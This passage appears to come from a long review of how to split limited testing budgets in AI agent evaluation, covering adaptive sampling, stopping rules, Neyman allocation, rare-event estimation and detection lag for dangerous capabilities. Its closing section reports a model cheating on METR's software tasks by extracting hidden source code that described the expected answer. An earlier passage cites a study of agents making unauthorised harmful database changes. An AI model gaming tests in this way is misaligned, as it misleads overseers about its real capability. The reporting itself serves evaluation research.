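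Two ablations (reruns with part of the method changed) suggest that the method's details matter little. Removing the four features that determine the impact made no significant difference at any budget, and giving the prediction more weight than two trials mattered only at the smallest budget. Neither ablation changed the impact numbers.

All 30 replays reshuffle the same 824 results, so a small p-value in the significance tests means that a difference doesn't depend on the order of those results. It provides no evidence that the difference would hold for another set of scenarios or another agent.

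### What the savings consist of

Of the 70 scenarios, 24 never failed in any recorded trial. Uniform testing used 34.2% of its 50 trials on them, while Thompson sampling with context used 2.8%. Some of them may still be unsafe, because a scenario that fails 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of passing ten trials in a row. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few trials is unexamined rather than safe.

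They also report five times as many points per dollar, with 50 trials costing $0.067 under their method and $0.098 under uniform testing. But these sums cover only the simulated customer, because the logs did not consistently record the agent's cost. In Kapoor and colleagues' *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which used a different agent setup, one pass through the 50 airline tasks cost $17.85 with GPT-4.1 and $180.49 with Claude Opus 4.1. If the agent's costs were similar here, the fivefold figure applies to only a tiny part of the total cost. The missing agent costs do not affect the saving in trials.

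The score also leaves out the cost of a trial. Under the rule of equal marginal value, testers would divide each scenario's score by that cost, which Maji and Ghose Chowdhury name as a next step. This change might make little difference among airline conversations of similar length.

### Finding the same failure again

The method earns full points each time a scenario fails, even if the same scenario has failed before. The oracle's 250 points at 50 trials come from 50 failures with an impact of 5 each. Some scenarios had up to 17 trials, so three of them could supply all 50 failures.

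Suppose a tester can run ten trials. One scenario always fails, ten others each fail half the time, and every failure has an impact of 5. Running the first scenario ten times earns 50 points and reveals one problem. Running each of the others once earns an average of 25 points and reveals an average of five problems. The second plan is better for a team that wants a list of things to fix, but the first scores higher on Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's objective. They acknowledge that more failures need not mean more diverse failures, but they don't report how many distinct scenarios failed under each rule.

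The replay hides this problem because each scenario has at most 17 recorded results, so a rule has to move on once it has used them. A live agent can be tested on the same scenario indefinitely. Thompson sampling would then increasingly settle on the scenario with the highest product of impact and failure rate, because the twentieth identical failure counts as much as the first under this objective, whereas the example in the first section assumed diminishing returns.

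The piles also explain much of why the advantage shrinks at large budgets. Uniform testing averaged about 1.2 points per trial at every budget, but the oracle's average fell from 5 points at 50 trials to 1.5 at 700 because it ran out of failures to pick. Live testing would not have that limit, so the convergence at 700 trials is weak evidence of what a large live budget would achieve.

A simple fix is to stop running a scenario once it has failed, or to give repeated failures fewer points. Some repetition is useful, because a team will want to know whether a cancellation goes wrong once in twenty attempts or every time, but measuring that rate precisely requires a different stopping rule. Results from adaptive testing also give a misleading estimate of overall reliability. About 87% of trials under Thompson sampling ended in failure, compared with 43% under uniform testing of the same agent.

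### Faulty tests look like the best targets

A test with a wrong answer key fails a correct agent every time. Its estimated failure rate therefore approaches 1, and if its impact is 5, its score nears the maximum. A method that prioritizes frequent failures will tend to select such tests repeatedly.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 25 of this benchmark's 50 airline tasks, including answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy and ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page lists known problems in 24 of the 50, and in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only the other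 26. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury used all 50 unmodified. Nobody has shown how many of the failures they counted were real, but some of the 86.1% may well be correct behaviour that the program marked as wrong.

Kirgis and colleagues began their search for faulty tasks with those that agents passed less than 5% of the time. A failure-seeking score ranks these same tasks highest, so adaptive testing could find broken tests quickly, provided that somebody reads a transcript after the first few failures instead of letting the method continue.

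The impact labels can also understate the potential harm in tasks where the agent should refuse a request. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. In one of them, a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The correct actions only look up information, so a literal reading of the rule gives an impact of 1. Yet the likely mistake is to cancel the booking and pay out the money, which is the kind of action that should get a 5. Some of these tasks may have received a higher label because of how the customer's request is worded. A safer rule would label each task by the worst thing the agent could do. Alternatively, testers could label the severity after the run from what the agent did, as Rabanser and colleagues do.

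### Ranks used as quantities

The impact numbers rank four kinds of scenario. A tester who multiplies them by a failure rate also has to assume that an irreversible mistake is exactly five times as bad as a wrong lookup. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury give no evidence for that ratio.

The choice can decide which scenario goes first. Suppose a cancellation fails 20% of the time and a lookup fails 90% of the time.

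| Impact of cancellation and lookup | Cancellation | Lookup | Runs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | Cancellation |
| 3 and 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Lookup |

Both scales rank the cancellation as worse than the lookup, so knowing only the order of the harms gives no reason to prefer either scale. The cancellation comes first whenever its impact is more than 4.5 times the lookup's. As with the dashboard's weight, more trials can't determine the ratio between the two impacts.

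Critics of risk scores have long objected to multiplying ratings. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that ordinal scales only rank items, so multiplying their values has no mathematical foundation. In IT security, *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) shows that scenarios with the same multiplied score can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand. Engineers often multiply ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection into a "risk priority number". The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) uses this method for quality checks in particle therapy for cancer, but acknowledges that the product is not a reliable way to set priorities, especially when a harm is severe but rare.

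Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's score is sounder than the engineers' because one of its two factors, the failure rate, is a real quantity. If the impacts were amounts of harm, for example in money, the product would be an expected loss. Because they are ranks from 1 to 5, the score mainly underrates rare disasters. An irreversible scenario that fails less than 20% of the time can't outrank a lookup that always fails, however bad the irreversible mistake is. If that mistake were a hundred times as bad as a wrong lookup, the threshold should be 1%.

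Rabanser and colleagues also multiply the probability of a violation by its severity, using severity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, but they keep the resulting safety score out of their overall reliability score. They argue that an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

### Stronger agents and rarer failures

GPT-4o, the agent in Yao and colleagues' 2024 tests, failed 43% of Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's trials under uniform testing. When failures are that common, an adaptive method learns within a few trials where to look for them. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that the most recent ones break the airline's rules much less often.

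Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models on 20 office tasks, for 2,128 runs in total, and checked the database after each run for harmful changes that the task did not authorise. The weakest model caused damage in 7 of the 20 tasks. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage in only one task, in 5 of its 32 runs, so a single run of that task would miss the problem 84% of the time.

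Suppose a tester has 50 trials for 20 such tasks with equal impact. Splitting them evenly gives each task two or three trials and about a 35% chance of seeing the damage. Before the first failure, Thompson sampling has only passes to use, so it too will mostly move from task to task. After a failure it can produce many more, but by then the tester has already found the problem. Its advantage over even testing is therefore likely to be smallest for finding the first failure, which is the discovery that matters most. Impact labels would help if the dangerous task had a higher label than the others, and information about earlier failures on similar tasks would also help.

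Maji and Ghose Chowdhury justify small budgets by the need to retest an agent after every change to its model, prompt or policy. But a total score can hide the failures such a change causes. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) removed an airline agent's tool for cancelling reservations. The three previously passed tasks that needed the tool all failed, yet total passes rose from 25 to 27 out of 50 because other tasks happened to go better. Reruns showed that two of the three original passes were luck, but the damaged agent still passed none of the three tasks. Yadav concludes that testers should score each group of related scenarios separately and publish how well the tests cover each requirement.

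New damage appears in scenarios that used to pass. If testers start Thompson sampling with last month's results, it will select those scenarios least often. If they start from scratch each time, they lose what they learned from earlier tests. Setting aside some trials for scenarios that used to pass would reduce the problem, but it would lower the score on Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's measure.

### From airline scenarios to different AI systems

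All the study's scenarios concern one agent in one business, and Maji and Ghose Chowdhury say the most important next step is replication on other benchmarks. Using the score to divide trials between different AI systems would require more than replication.

The impact numbers would have to be comparable across systems, but a scale whose top grade is "irreversible" would give cancelling a flight the same grade as deleting a hospital's records. Failure would also have to mean the same thing in each test. In the airline tests, an agent fails when it doesn't complete the task correctly, whereas in a test of hacking skills, the worrying result is that the model succeeds.

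Like the Canadian benefits assessment, the score doesn't account for how many cases a system handles. Within a single airline, testers could correct for this with records of what customers ask for, but with an unreleased system they would have to guess what users will ask for.

Differences in the price of a trial may be tolerable among airline conversations, but they become decisive between systems. Suppose an airline scenario has an impact of 5, fails half the time and costs $1 per trial, while a hacking scenario has an impact of 5, fails 5% of the time and costs $100 per trial. Multiplying impact by failure rate gives scores of 2.5 and 0.25, a ratio of 10 to 1, or 1,000 to 1 per dollar. But if a harmful act of hacking is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongly cancelled flight, the hacking test is worth ten times as much per dollar as the airline test. A scale from 1 to 5 can't represent such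 a large difference in harm.

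## Stopping tests when the estimate is precise enough

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's score allocates trials to the scenarios with the most harmful and frequent failures. That suits a team looking for faults, but many evaluators want to know how often a model succeeds at a task. Once they know that well enough, further trials add little. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released optstop, a free tool that ends a test once the estimate of the model's performance is precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces the tool to evaluators, and Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) sets out the statistics and the tests. Here, a project is a test question or a group of questions, and the budget is a number of trials.

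### Two levels of uncertainty

A model that passes 15 of 20 trials has an observed success rate of 75%, but its true rate could easily be 65% or 85%. A credible interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. Given the data and the statistical model's assumptions, the true rate has a 97% probability of lying inside a 97% credible interval. The interval narrows as trials accumulate. The evaluator chooses a target width, such as 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

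The tool tracks an interval for each question, based on its repetitions, and another for the average of each group of questions, usually one model on one benchmark. It stops repeating a question once that question's interval is narrow enough. Once the interval for a group's average is narrow enough, the tool skips all the group's remaining trials, even if it has not yet asked the model some of the questions.

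With ten repetitions per question and a target interval width of 0.05, the savings on pass/fail tests have to come from the upper level, because ten repetitions are too few to reach the target on any single question. By Pilditch's formula, the interval is still about 0.25 wide when the model answers a question correctly all ten times, and narrowing it to 0.05 would take nearly 60 correct answers in a row.

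To estimate the group's average, the tool uses a hierarchical model. Each question has its own success rate θᵢ, and all these rates come from one shared distribution:

logit(θᵢ) = μ + σzᵢ, where zᵢ follows a standard normal distribution

The logit, ln(θ/(1 − θ)), stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. The number μ describes how well the model does on a typical question, and σ describes how much the questions differ. The tool estimates μ, σ and every θᵢ from the trials. If a model passes its only trial of a question in a group where it usually fails, the estimate for that question rises somewhat but stays well below 100%. As the question gets more trials, its own results count for more in the estimate.

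Separating the questions can save many trials. If every trial were a toss of the same fair coin, an interval of 0.05 would take about 1,900 trials. On a benchmark where the model averaged about 50%, optstop needed 815, probably because the model got some questions right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, so repetitions of a question varied less than coin tosses do.

### Two stopping rules and a safeguard

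The precision rule stops testing a group when its interval is narrower than the target. The stabilisation rule is a fallback for groups that would need too many trials to reach that target. It fits a straight line to the latest interval widths and stops testing the group if the line is almost flat. The slope is the closest the tool comes to a marginal value, because it shows how much precision recent trials have added. The stabilisation rule may seldom matter in practice. None of Pilditch's nine main tests would have triggered it under the default settings, and the separate test of the rule used synthetic data and a slope limit 100 times looser than the default. A group that meets neither rule runs to the end of its planned budget.

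Early stopping is most dangerous when success is rare. A model that solves a hacking task once in 200 attempts will usually begin with a long run of failures, and the interval will narrow around zero. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of 0.05 effectively becomes 0.01. Pilditch simulated a model that succeeded in about 0.65% of trials. Without this adjustment, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, while with it, optstop ran 910 trials and estimated 0.8%.

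However, that simulation turned the safeguard on for estimates below 10%, not the default 1%. The premature estimate was 2.7%, so the default setting might not have caught it.

The safeguard also adds trials only when successes are rare. Pilditch reasons that a rare success reveals a capability, while a rare failure on a task the model can clearly do matters less. This reasoning doesn't suit a refusal test in which evaluators score each refusal as a success. A model that refuses 99.5% of dangerous requests would get no extra trials, even though the evaluators are worried about the other 0.5%. They can fix this by scoring each harmful answer as a success (1) instead.

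### Nine settings and what they saved

Pilditch ran every planned trial and recorded where optstop would have stopped, so the shortened test could be compared with the full one. The nine settings combined three kinds of scoring with three levels of performance, and each used about 200 questions with ten repetitions. The three pass/fail settings used public benchmarks, with GPT-3.5 Turbo tested on MATH and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and MMLU. The other six tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on WritingBench, also public, with answers capped at 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens to produce low, medium and high scores.

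| Planned trials saved | Low performance | Middling | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 84% (MATH) | 59% (GPQA Diamond) | 77% (MMLU) |
| Grade from 0 to 10 | 75% | 57% | 92% |
| Continuous score | 97% | 93% | 95% |

Stopping early saves the most testing when scores are continuous, because each score carries more information than a pass or a fail. Scores from the shortened tests differed from those of the full tests by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a stricter, question-by-question comparison, the two versions were equivalent in six settings, and the result was inconclusive in the other three until Pilditch pooled all nine.

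AISI cautions that leaner designs may save less. For example, in another of Pilditch's runs, the tool stopped at trial 247 whether the plan was for 250 trials or 500, saving 1% of the first plan and half of the second. The savings also depend on the target. Across three benchmarks with 1,500 planned trials, optstop used 608 trials with a target of 0.05 and 117 with a target of 0.2.

These benchmarks have fairly short tasks, but some of the evaluations that AISI wants to make cheaper need hundreds of millions of tokens. Such evaluations tend to have fewer tasks and repetitions to cut, although each one cut saves far more tokens. Precision also can't make up for a token limit that stops the model too early, a problem that AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes. Even a narrow interval can miss the true rate. In Pilditch's simulations, nominal 94% intervals contained it only about 80%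 of the time.

### Variance as an allocation score

An evaluator can use the same statistics to divide a fixed number of runs among tasks. A single run of a pass/fail task with failure rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Averaging n runs divides the variance by n. If several tasks have equal weight and cost, the variance of their average score is therefore proportional to the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ.

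One more run of task i reduces that sum by about pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ². Under the rule of equal marginal value, the reduction should be the same for every task, which gives

nᵢ ∝ √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, divides runs among equally weighted tasks in proportion to the standard deviation of each task's results. For a task with failure rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Three tasks with failure rates of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 have standard deviations of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, so 110 runs split into 50, 30 and 30.

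The score has three advantages over impact times failure rate. It needs no judgement about harm, its inputs come from the tests themselves, and it satisfies the equal-marginal-value rule exactly if the tester's goal is lower variance. But the gain in this example is small, since an even split would need only about 117 runs for the same precision. In an experiment in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), an approximate version of the rule had about 84% of the squared error of simple random sampling, compared with 91% for an equal split among the same groups of test inputs.

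A tester also has to estimate p before using it. The procedure in *Position* (2025) runs every question a few times, estimates each question's standard deviation (the square root of its variance) and then divides the remaining budget in proportion to these estimates. With five pilot runs, task B has a 59% chance of passing all five. If it does, its estimated standard deviation is zero and it gets no more runs. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research in which a small pilot made Neyman allocation less efficient than an equal split. *TS-Neyman* (2026) uses Thompson sampling to deal with unlucky early estimates.

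### Four aims, four splits

Suppose the tester knows all three failure rates. The best division of the 110 runs still depends on what the runs are for.

| Aim | A (fails 50%) | B (fails 10%) | C (fails 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most precise average over the tasks | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| The same interval width for each task | 64 | 23 | 23 |
| As many failures as possible | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| A failure in as many tasks as possible | 16 | 89 | 5 |

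Searching for failures means running every test on C, which finds 99 failures on average, compared with 55 under Neyman allocation, but reveals nothing about A or B. Neyman allocation gives B and C the same number of tests, because a task that fails 10% of the time is as unpredictable as one that fails 90% of the time. Both calculations are reproducible, and more data would not make the two allocations agree, because the failure rates are already known.

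The second row follows from optstop's precision rule if each task is its own group and all tasks have the same target. The number of runs is then proportional to the variance instead of its square root, so two testers who both want precision can disagree about how to divide the runs.

The last row assumes that the tester fixes the numbers of runs in advance and counts only the first failure in each task. Most runs then go to B, where a failure is hardest to find. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) analyses the same problem for attempts to solve questions. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, an attempt made after k others adds p(1 − p)ᵏ to the expected number of solved questions. With a small budget, the best plan skips the questions where success is least likely. A safety tester who followed this plan would skip the least likely dangerous behaviours.

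If the tester can drop each task after its first failure, seeing a failure in all three takes about 13 runs on average. Which task to try next depends on what the tester already knows. In Bae's replays of maths, code and proof problems, Thompson sampling raised the share of problems solved in the hardest set from 14% to 27% when it had a related model's past results on the same problems. Without such results, no method Bae tried did better than taking the unsolved problems in turn.

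### Noisy judges and the best candidate

Two studies from 2026 apply the same ideas to other aims. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) considers language models that grade other models' answers. A judge may grade the same answer differently each time, so testers average several grades. The method is designed to keep the largest error in any average as small as possible. It first collects the same number of grades for every answer, then sends each further query to the answer with the highest ratio of estimated variance to queries so far. It uses a high estimate of the variance so that an answer doesn't stop getting queries too soon just because its first few grades were similar.

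The experiment replayed stored grades for 1,000 answers. When GPT-4.1 nano graded helpfulness, the largest error after 50,000 queries was 0.27 under the adaptive method and 0.41 under an even split. After 100,000 queries, the even split's largest error was still 0.29. Saha and colleagues conclude that the adaptive method needs about half as many queries. Across two judges and four qualities, the adaptive method at 50,000 queries beat the even split at 100,000 in four of the eight cases and did worse in the other four. The result also depends on a setting that they tuned on these experiments, and a poor choice removed most of the advantage. The method reduces only random error. If a judge gives an answer the same wrong grade every time, the grades have no variance, so the method sends no further queries to that answer.

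*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) describes a way to search for the best combination of model, prompt and settings without spending more on tests than the improvement is worth. The method gives each combination a Gittins index, which is the lowest score an alternative would need before it made sense to stop testing that combination and take the alternative.

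For example, suppose a candidate has an estimated accuracy of 0.70, and one last batch of questions is equally likely to move the estimate to 0.75 or 0.65. The batch costs as much as 0.01 of accuracy is worth. After running it, the tester will take the candidate if the estimate rises and an alternative with score α if it falls. The expected value is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × α − 0.01, which equals α when α is 0.73, so the candidate's index is 0.73. If a rival has finished testing at 0.72, the batch is worth running. If the batch cost twice as much, the index would fall to 0.71, and the tester should take the rival. The index rises with uncertainty and falls with the cost of a trial, which Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's score leaves out.

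Xie and colleagues tested their method by replaying stored results on four benchmarks, with up to 1,500 candidates per subject. The method often found a candidate almost as good as the best for 1% to 2% of the cost of testing everything, and its stopping rule typically ended the search at 1% to 10% of that cost. Established optimisation methods sometimes did slightly better on subjects with few questions. The user has to set the exchange rate between money and accuracy, and Xie and colleagues chose theirs with the help of the same benchmarks. The method also stops testing weak candidates early, which is efficient for a company choosing a model to deploy, but a safety tester may need to know how bad the weak ones are.

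### Rare catastrophic behaviour

A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs has a standard deviation of about 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a task that fails half the time. Neyman allocation would therefore give the rare behaviour one-fiftieth as many runs. This is right if both failure rates feed into one average, because an error in the rare rate barely changes the average, but it makes no sense if the rare behaviour is a catastrophe.

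Absolute precision is the wrong measure there. An interval from 0 to 0.05 includes failure rates of one in 100 and one in 10,000, and the expected loss is 100 times higher at the first rate. If the tester in the example wanted to estimate every failure rate to within the same percentage of its value, the 110 runs would split into about 11 for A, 98 for B and 1 for C.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that people may query a model billions of times a day. At a billion queries, a behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000 would occur about 100,000 times a day, but a test of 2,000 trials has an 18% chance of showing it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 trials. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, likewise expect behaviour that never appeared in testing to become prominent after release.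 Optstop's safeguard does not solve this problem, because its pass/fail model keeps every question's success rate between about 0.25% and 99.75% for numerical reasons, so it cannot represent a rate of one in 10,000.

Some methods make rare events easier to find. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* takes samples from deliberately unsafe versions of a model, which produce harmful answers more often, and corrects for the difference. It can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from hundreds of samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep the original model and move the budget towards unfinished answers that look likely to end in the rare event. They judge this from the model's internal signals, which many outside testers can't see. With either method, the tester first has to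 decide which event to look for. Estimates also depend on the prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how likely each of 12 models was to use excessive resources, and the results varied a lot between sets of prompts.

### Precise answers to unimportant questions

Neyman allocation would give task A the most runs even if A tested whether a model formats its references correctly and B tested whether it helps with a weapon. Testers can prevent this by multiplying each task's standard deviation by a weight. If B matters ten times as much as each of the others, the split becomes 14, 87 and 9. But choosing a weight of ten requires a judgement about harm, and variance was attractive as a score mainly because it avoided such judgements.

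With optstop, evaluators can group tests by labels such as "safety-critical" and set different targets for different groups. This is sensible, but setting a tighter target for a group is another way of giving it more weight. Pilditch hopes that evaluators will spend the trials they save on rare events and on tasks at the edge of a model's ability. Optstop does not measure which of these uses would prevent more harm.

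A stopping rule could instead depend on the decision that the test informs. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model succeeds at a hacking task more than 20% of the time. After 20 successes in 40 trials, the 97% interval runs from roughly 33% to 67%, which is entirely above 20%, so the developer can decide to add them. Narrowing the interval to a width of 0.05 could take more than 1,800 further trials without changing that decision. But if the model's true rate is 19%, an interval 0.05 wide would probably still include 20%, and the tester would have reason to continue after optstop had stopped.

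## How a small budget distorts capability tests

Testers who are short of money leave out the hardest tasks and stop the model before it has finished, so even a precise estimate of a model's capability can be far too low. In this section, a project is an AI system or a risk area, and the budget is money or tokens.

The error matters most near a danger threshold, a capability level at which a developer or government has said it will act. Detection lag is the time between AI systems crossing such a threshold and the tests showing it.

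### The highest test a system passes

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put all dangers on one scale from 0 to 10 and assume that each test checks for one level. Their estimate of a system's danger is the highest level at which it passes a test. In their model, tests may miss a capability the system has but never detect one it lacks, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

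A function r(u), the sensitivity of the tests at danger level u, describes how good they are. It is high where evaluators have many good tests and low where they have few. If the threshold is y* and the system's true level is y, the probability that the tests reveal the crossing is

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrating from y* to y

Only tests between the threshold and the system's true level affect the probability of detecting a crossing, because the system fails every test above its level and passing a test below the threshold doesn't show a crossing. With a threshold of 5 and a constant sensitivity of 0.5, this probability is 39% once the system reaches level 6, 63% at level 7 and 92% at level 10.

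Bova and colleagues compared good tests with weak ones as danger rose one level per time step. Their results fit a sensitivity of 2 for the good tests and 0.5 for the weak ones. They then cut both sensitivities to 0.1 above level 6, as if evaluators had run out of resources for harder tests.

| Coverage | Good tests: lag in steps | Good tests: crossing missed | Weak tests: lag in steps | Weak tests: crossing missed |
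|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal at all levels, threshold 5 | 0.5 | Almost never | 1.5 | Just under 10% |
| Sparse above 6, threshold 5 | Just under 0.5 | About 10% | 1.27 | 40% |
| Sparse above 6, higher threshold | About 1 | Over 80% | About 1 | Over 80% |

When the weak tests lose their upper levels, the lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, even though the chance of missing the crossing quadruples. The lag falls because it is averaged only over detected crossings, and the crossings that would have been detected late are now missed. A funder who judged testing programmes by lag alone would reward them for dropping the hard tests.

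These lags can't be converted into months. Bova and colleagues looked at published tests by METR and Apollo Research and concluded that sensitivities are still hard to infer from real evaluations, which can also produce false alarms and usually measure several things at once.

### Why the hardest tasks go first

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) replaced the abstract scale with METR's data on software tasks. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled human. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Bova assumed that this horizon doubles every seven months and simulated tests every three months from 2025 to 2030.

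The cost of a task with difficulty x is

c(x) = 2^(x/d)

so cost doubles with every d units of difficulty. If x counts doublings of human time, METR's data give a d of about 1, which means that a task twice as long costs about twice as much. AISI has since found something similar. In its hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the tokens an agent needs rise with human time to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, which corresponds to a d between 1 and 1.4.

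Bova's full test covers tasks from difficulty b, where the system succeeds 90% of the time, to difficulty u, where it succeeds 10% of the time. With r repeats per unit of difficulty, it costs

C = (rd / ln 2) × (2^(u/d) − 2^(b/d))

A tester with a smaller budget R drops the hardest tasks first and keeps r constant. The range then ends at

u′ = d × log₂(R ln 2 / (rd) + 2^(b/d))

Suppose the range runs from 0 to 4d. The full test costs 2⁴ − 1 = 15 relative units. Half of that is 7.5, and log₂(7.5 + 1) is about 3.1, so half the budget covers the range up to about 3.1d. The last column of the table is based on the assumptions that d is 1 and that the easiest task takes a human one hour.

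| Share of full budget | Highest difficulty | Share of tasks kept | Longest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4d | 100% | 16 hours |
| 50% | 3.1d | 77% | 8.5 hours |
| 25% | 2.25d | 56% | 4.75 hours |
| 10% | 1.3d | 33% | 2.5 hours |

A tester with a quarter of the money still runs more than half of the tasks, so the test may look fairly complete even though it omits the tasks that would reveal the most capable systems. If one system can do every task up to 5 hours long and another can do every task up to 16 hours long, both get 100% on the quarter-budget test. On the full test, the first gets 58% and the second gets 100%.

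Testers have a good reason to cut the hardest tests, because the hardest quarter of the range uses more than half of the money. If they instead kept the whole range and halved the repeats, each interval would be about 1.4 times as wide, but the most capable system would not look like a weaker one. Bova does not simulate that option.

### How the scoring method creates the lag

Bova compared two ways of turning results into a measure of capability. The first, which he calls business as usual, multiplies the success rate at each level by the level's difficulty and adds up the products. The second, METR's logistic estimator, fits a curve to the success rates and finds the difficulty at which the curve passes 50%.

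A small example shows why they behave so differently. Bova's danger threshold is a time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, which is about 291 hours, or difficulty 20. Take a system exactly at this threshold and test it at five levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty | Success rate | Difficulty × success | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90% | 16.2 | 1 |
| 19 | 75% | 14.25 | 2 |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 4 |
| 21 | 25% | 5.25 | 8 |
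| 22 | 10% | 2.2 | 16 |
| Total | | 47.9 | 31 |

A weighted score of 47.9 therefore marks the threshold. If the tester drops the top level, the test costs about half as much and the same system scores 45.7. If the tester also moves the range up as systems improve, as Bova does, the score doesn't reach 47.9 until the horizon is 0.92 doublings past the threshold, about six months later. Dropping the top two levels saves 77% of the money, but the score doesn't reach 47.9 until 3.5 doublings past the threshold, about two years later. By then, systems can do tasks 11 times as long as the threshold.

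Bova's simulations follow the same pattern. The weighted score works well only with close to the full budget. With less, the tests detect the crossing late, and larger cuts make it increasingly likely that they won't detect it before 2030.

The logistic estimator avoids the lag. In the example, the odds of success are 9 to 1 at difficulty 18 and 3 to 1 at difficulty 19, so they fall to a third with each level. Even if a tester can test only these two levels, the curve correctly predicts even odds at difficulty 20. Bova found no lags with this estimator and recommends that more evaluators use it.

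The simulation favours the logistic estimator, though. The simulated systems follow exactly the kind of curve that the estimator fits, all with the same slope, whereas Bova found that the slopes of real systems vary a lot. The simulated tester also centres each test on the system's true ability, which a real tester doesn't yet know.

Extrapolation also magnifies small errors. Suppose luck changes the two observed success rates from 90% and 75% to 85% and 80%. The estimated horizon is then eight times the true one. If luck instead changes them to 95% and 70%, the estimate is two-thirds of the true horizon. So a tester who skips the hard tasks may avoid a systematic lag, but needs many repeats of the easier ones to get a usable estimate.

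### Token limits turn unfinished work into failure

Testers can also save money by limiting the tokens a model may use on each task. This distorts results differently from dropping tasks, because an attempt that runs out of tokens counts as a failure. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI researchers, measured the effect. The researchers gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit answers repeatedly. In half of the attempts, it was told whether each answer was correct.

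| Benchmark | Usual token limit | AISI's limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

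The two large gains varied widely between models, with a spread nearly as large as the average gain. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving with larger budgets. AISI used only 12 FrontierMath tasks, so a few problems could account for much of this pattern. The evidence on hacking is stronger. All ten models that AISI tested on 71 hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

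AISI also estimated time horizons for hacking tasks, this time at 80% success. For the strongest recent models, the horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A tester who uses only the smaller budget will therefore underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

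Going from 2 hours to 14 takes about 2.8 doublings. AISI had previously estimated one doubling every 4.7 months, and at that rate a tester with the small budget would notice a 14-hour capability about 13 months late. AISI got these horizons from a logistic fit, the method that prevents the lag in Bova's simulations. A logistic fit can fill in results for tasks that nobody ran, but it can't correct results that were wrongly counted as failures.

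### One model with three time horizons

The treatment of cheating can shift a time horizon even further. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than from any public model it had tested with the same agent setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

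| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

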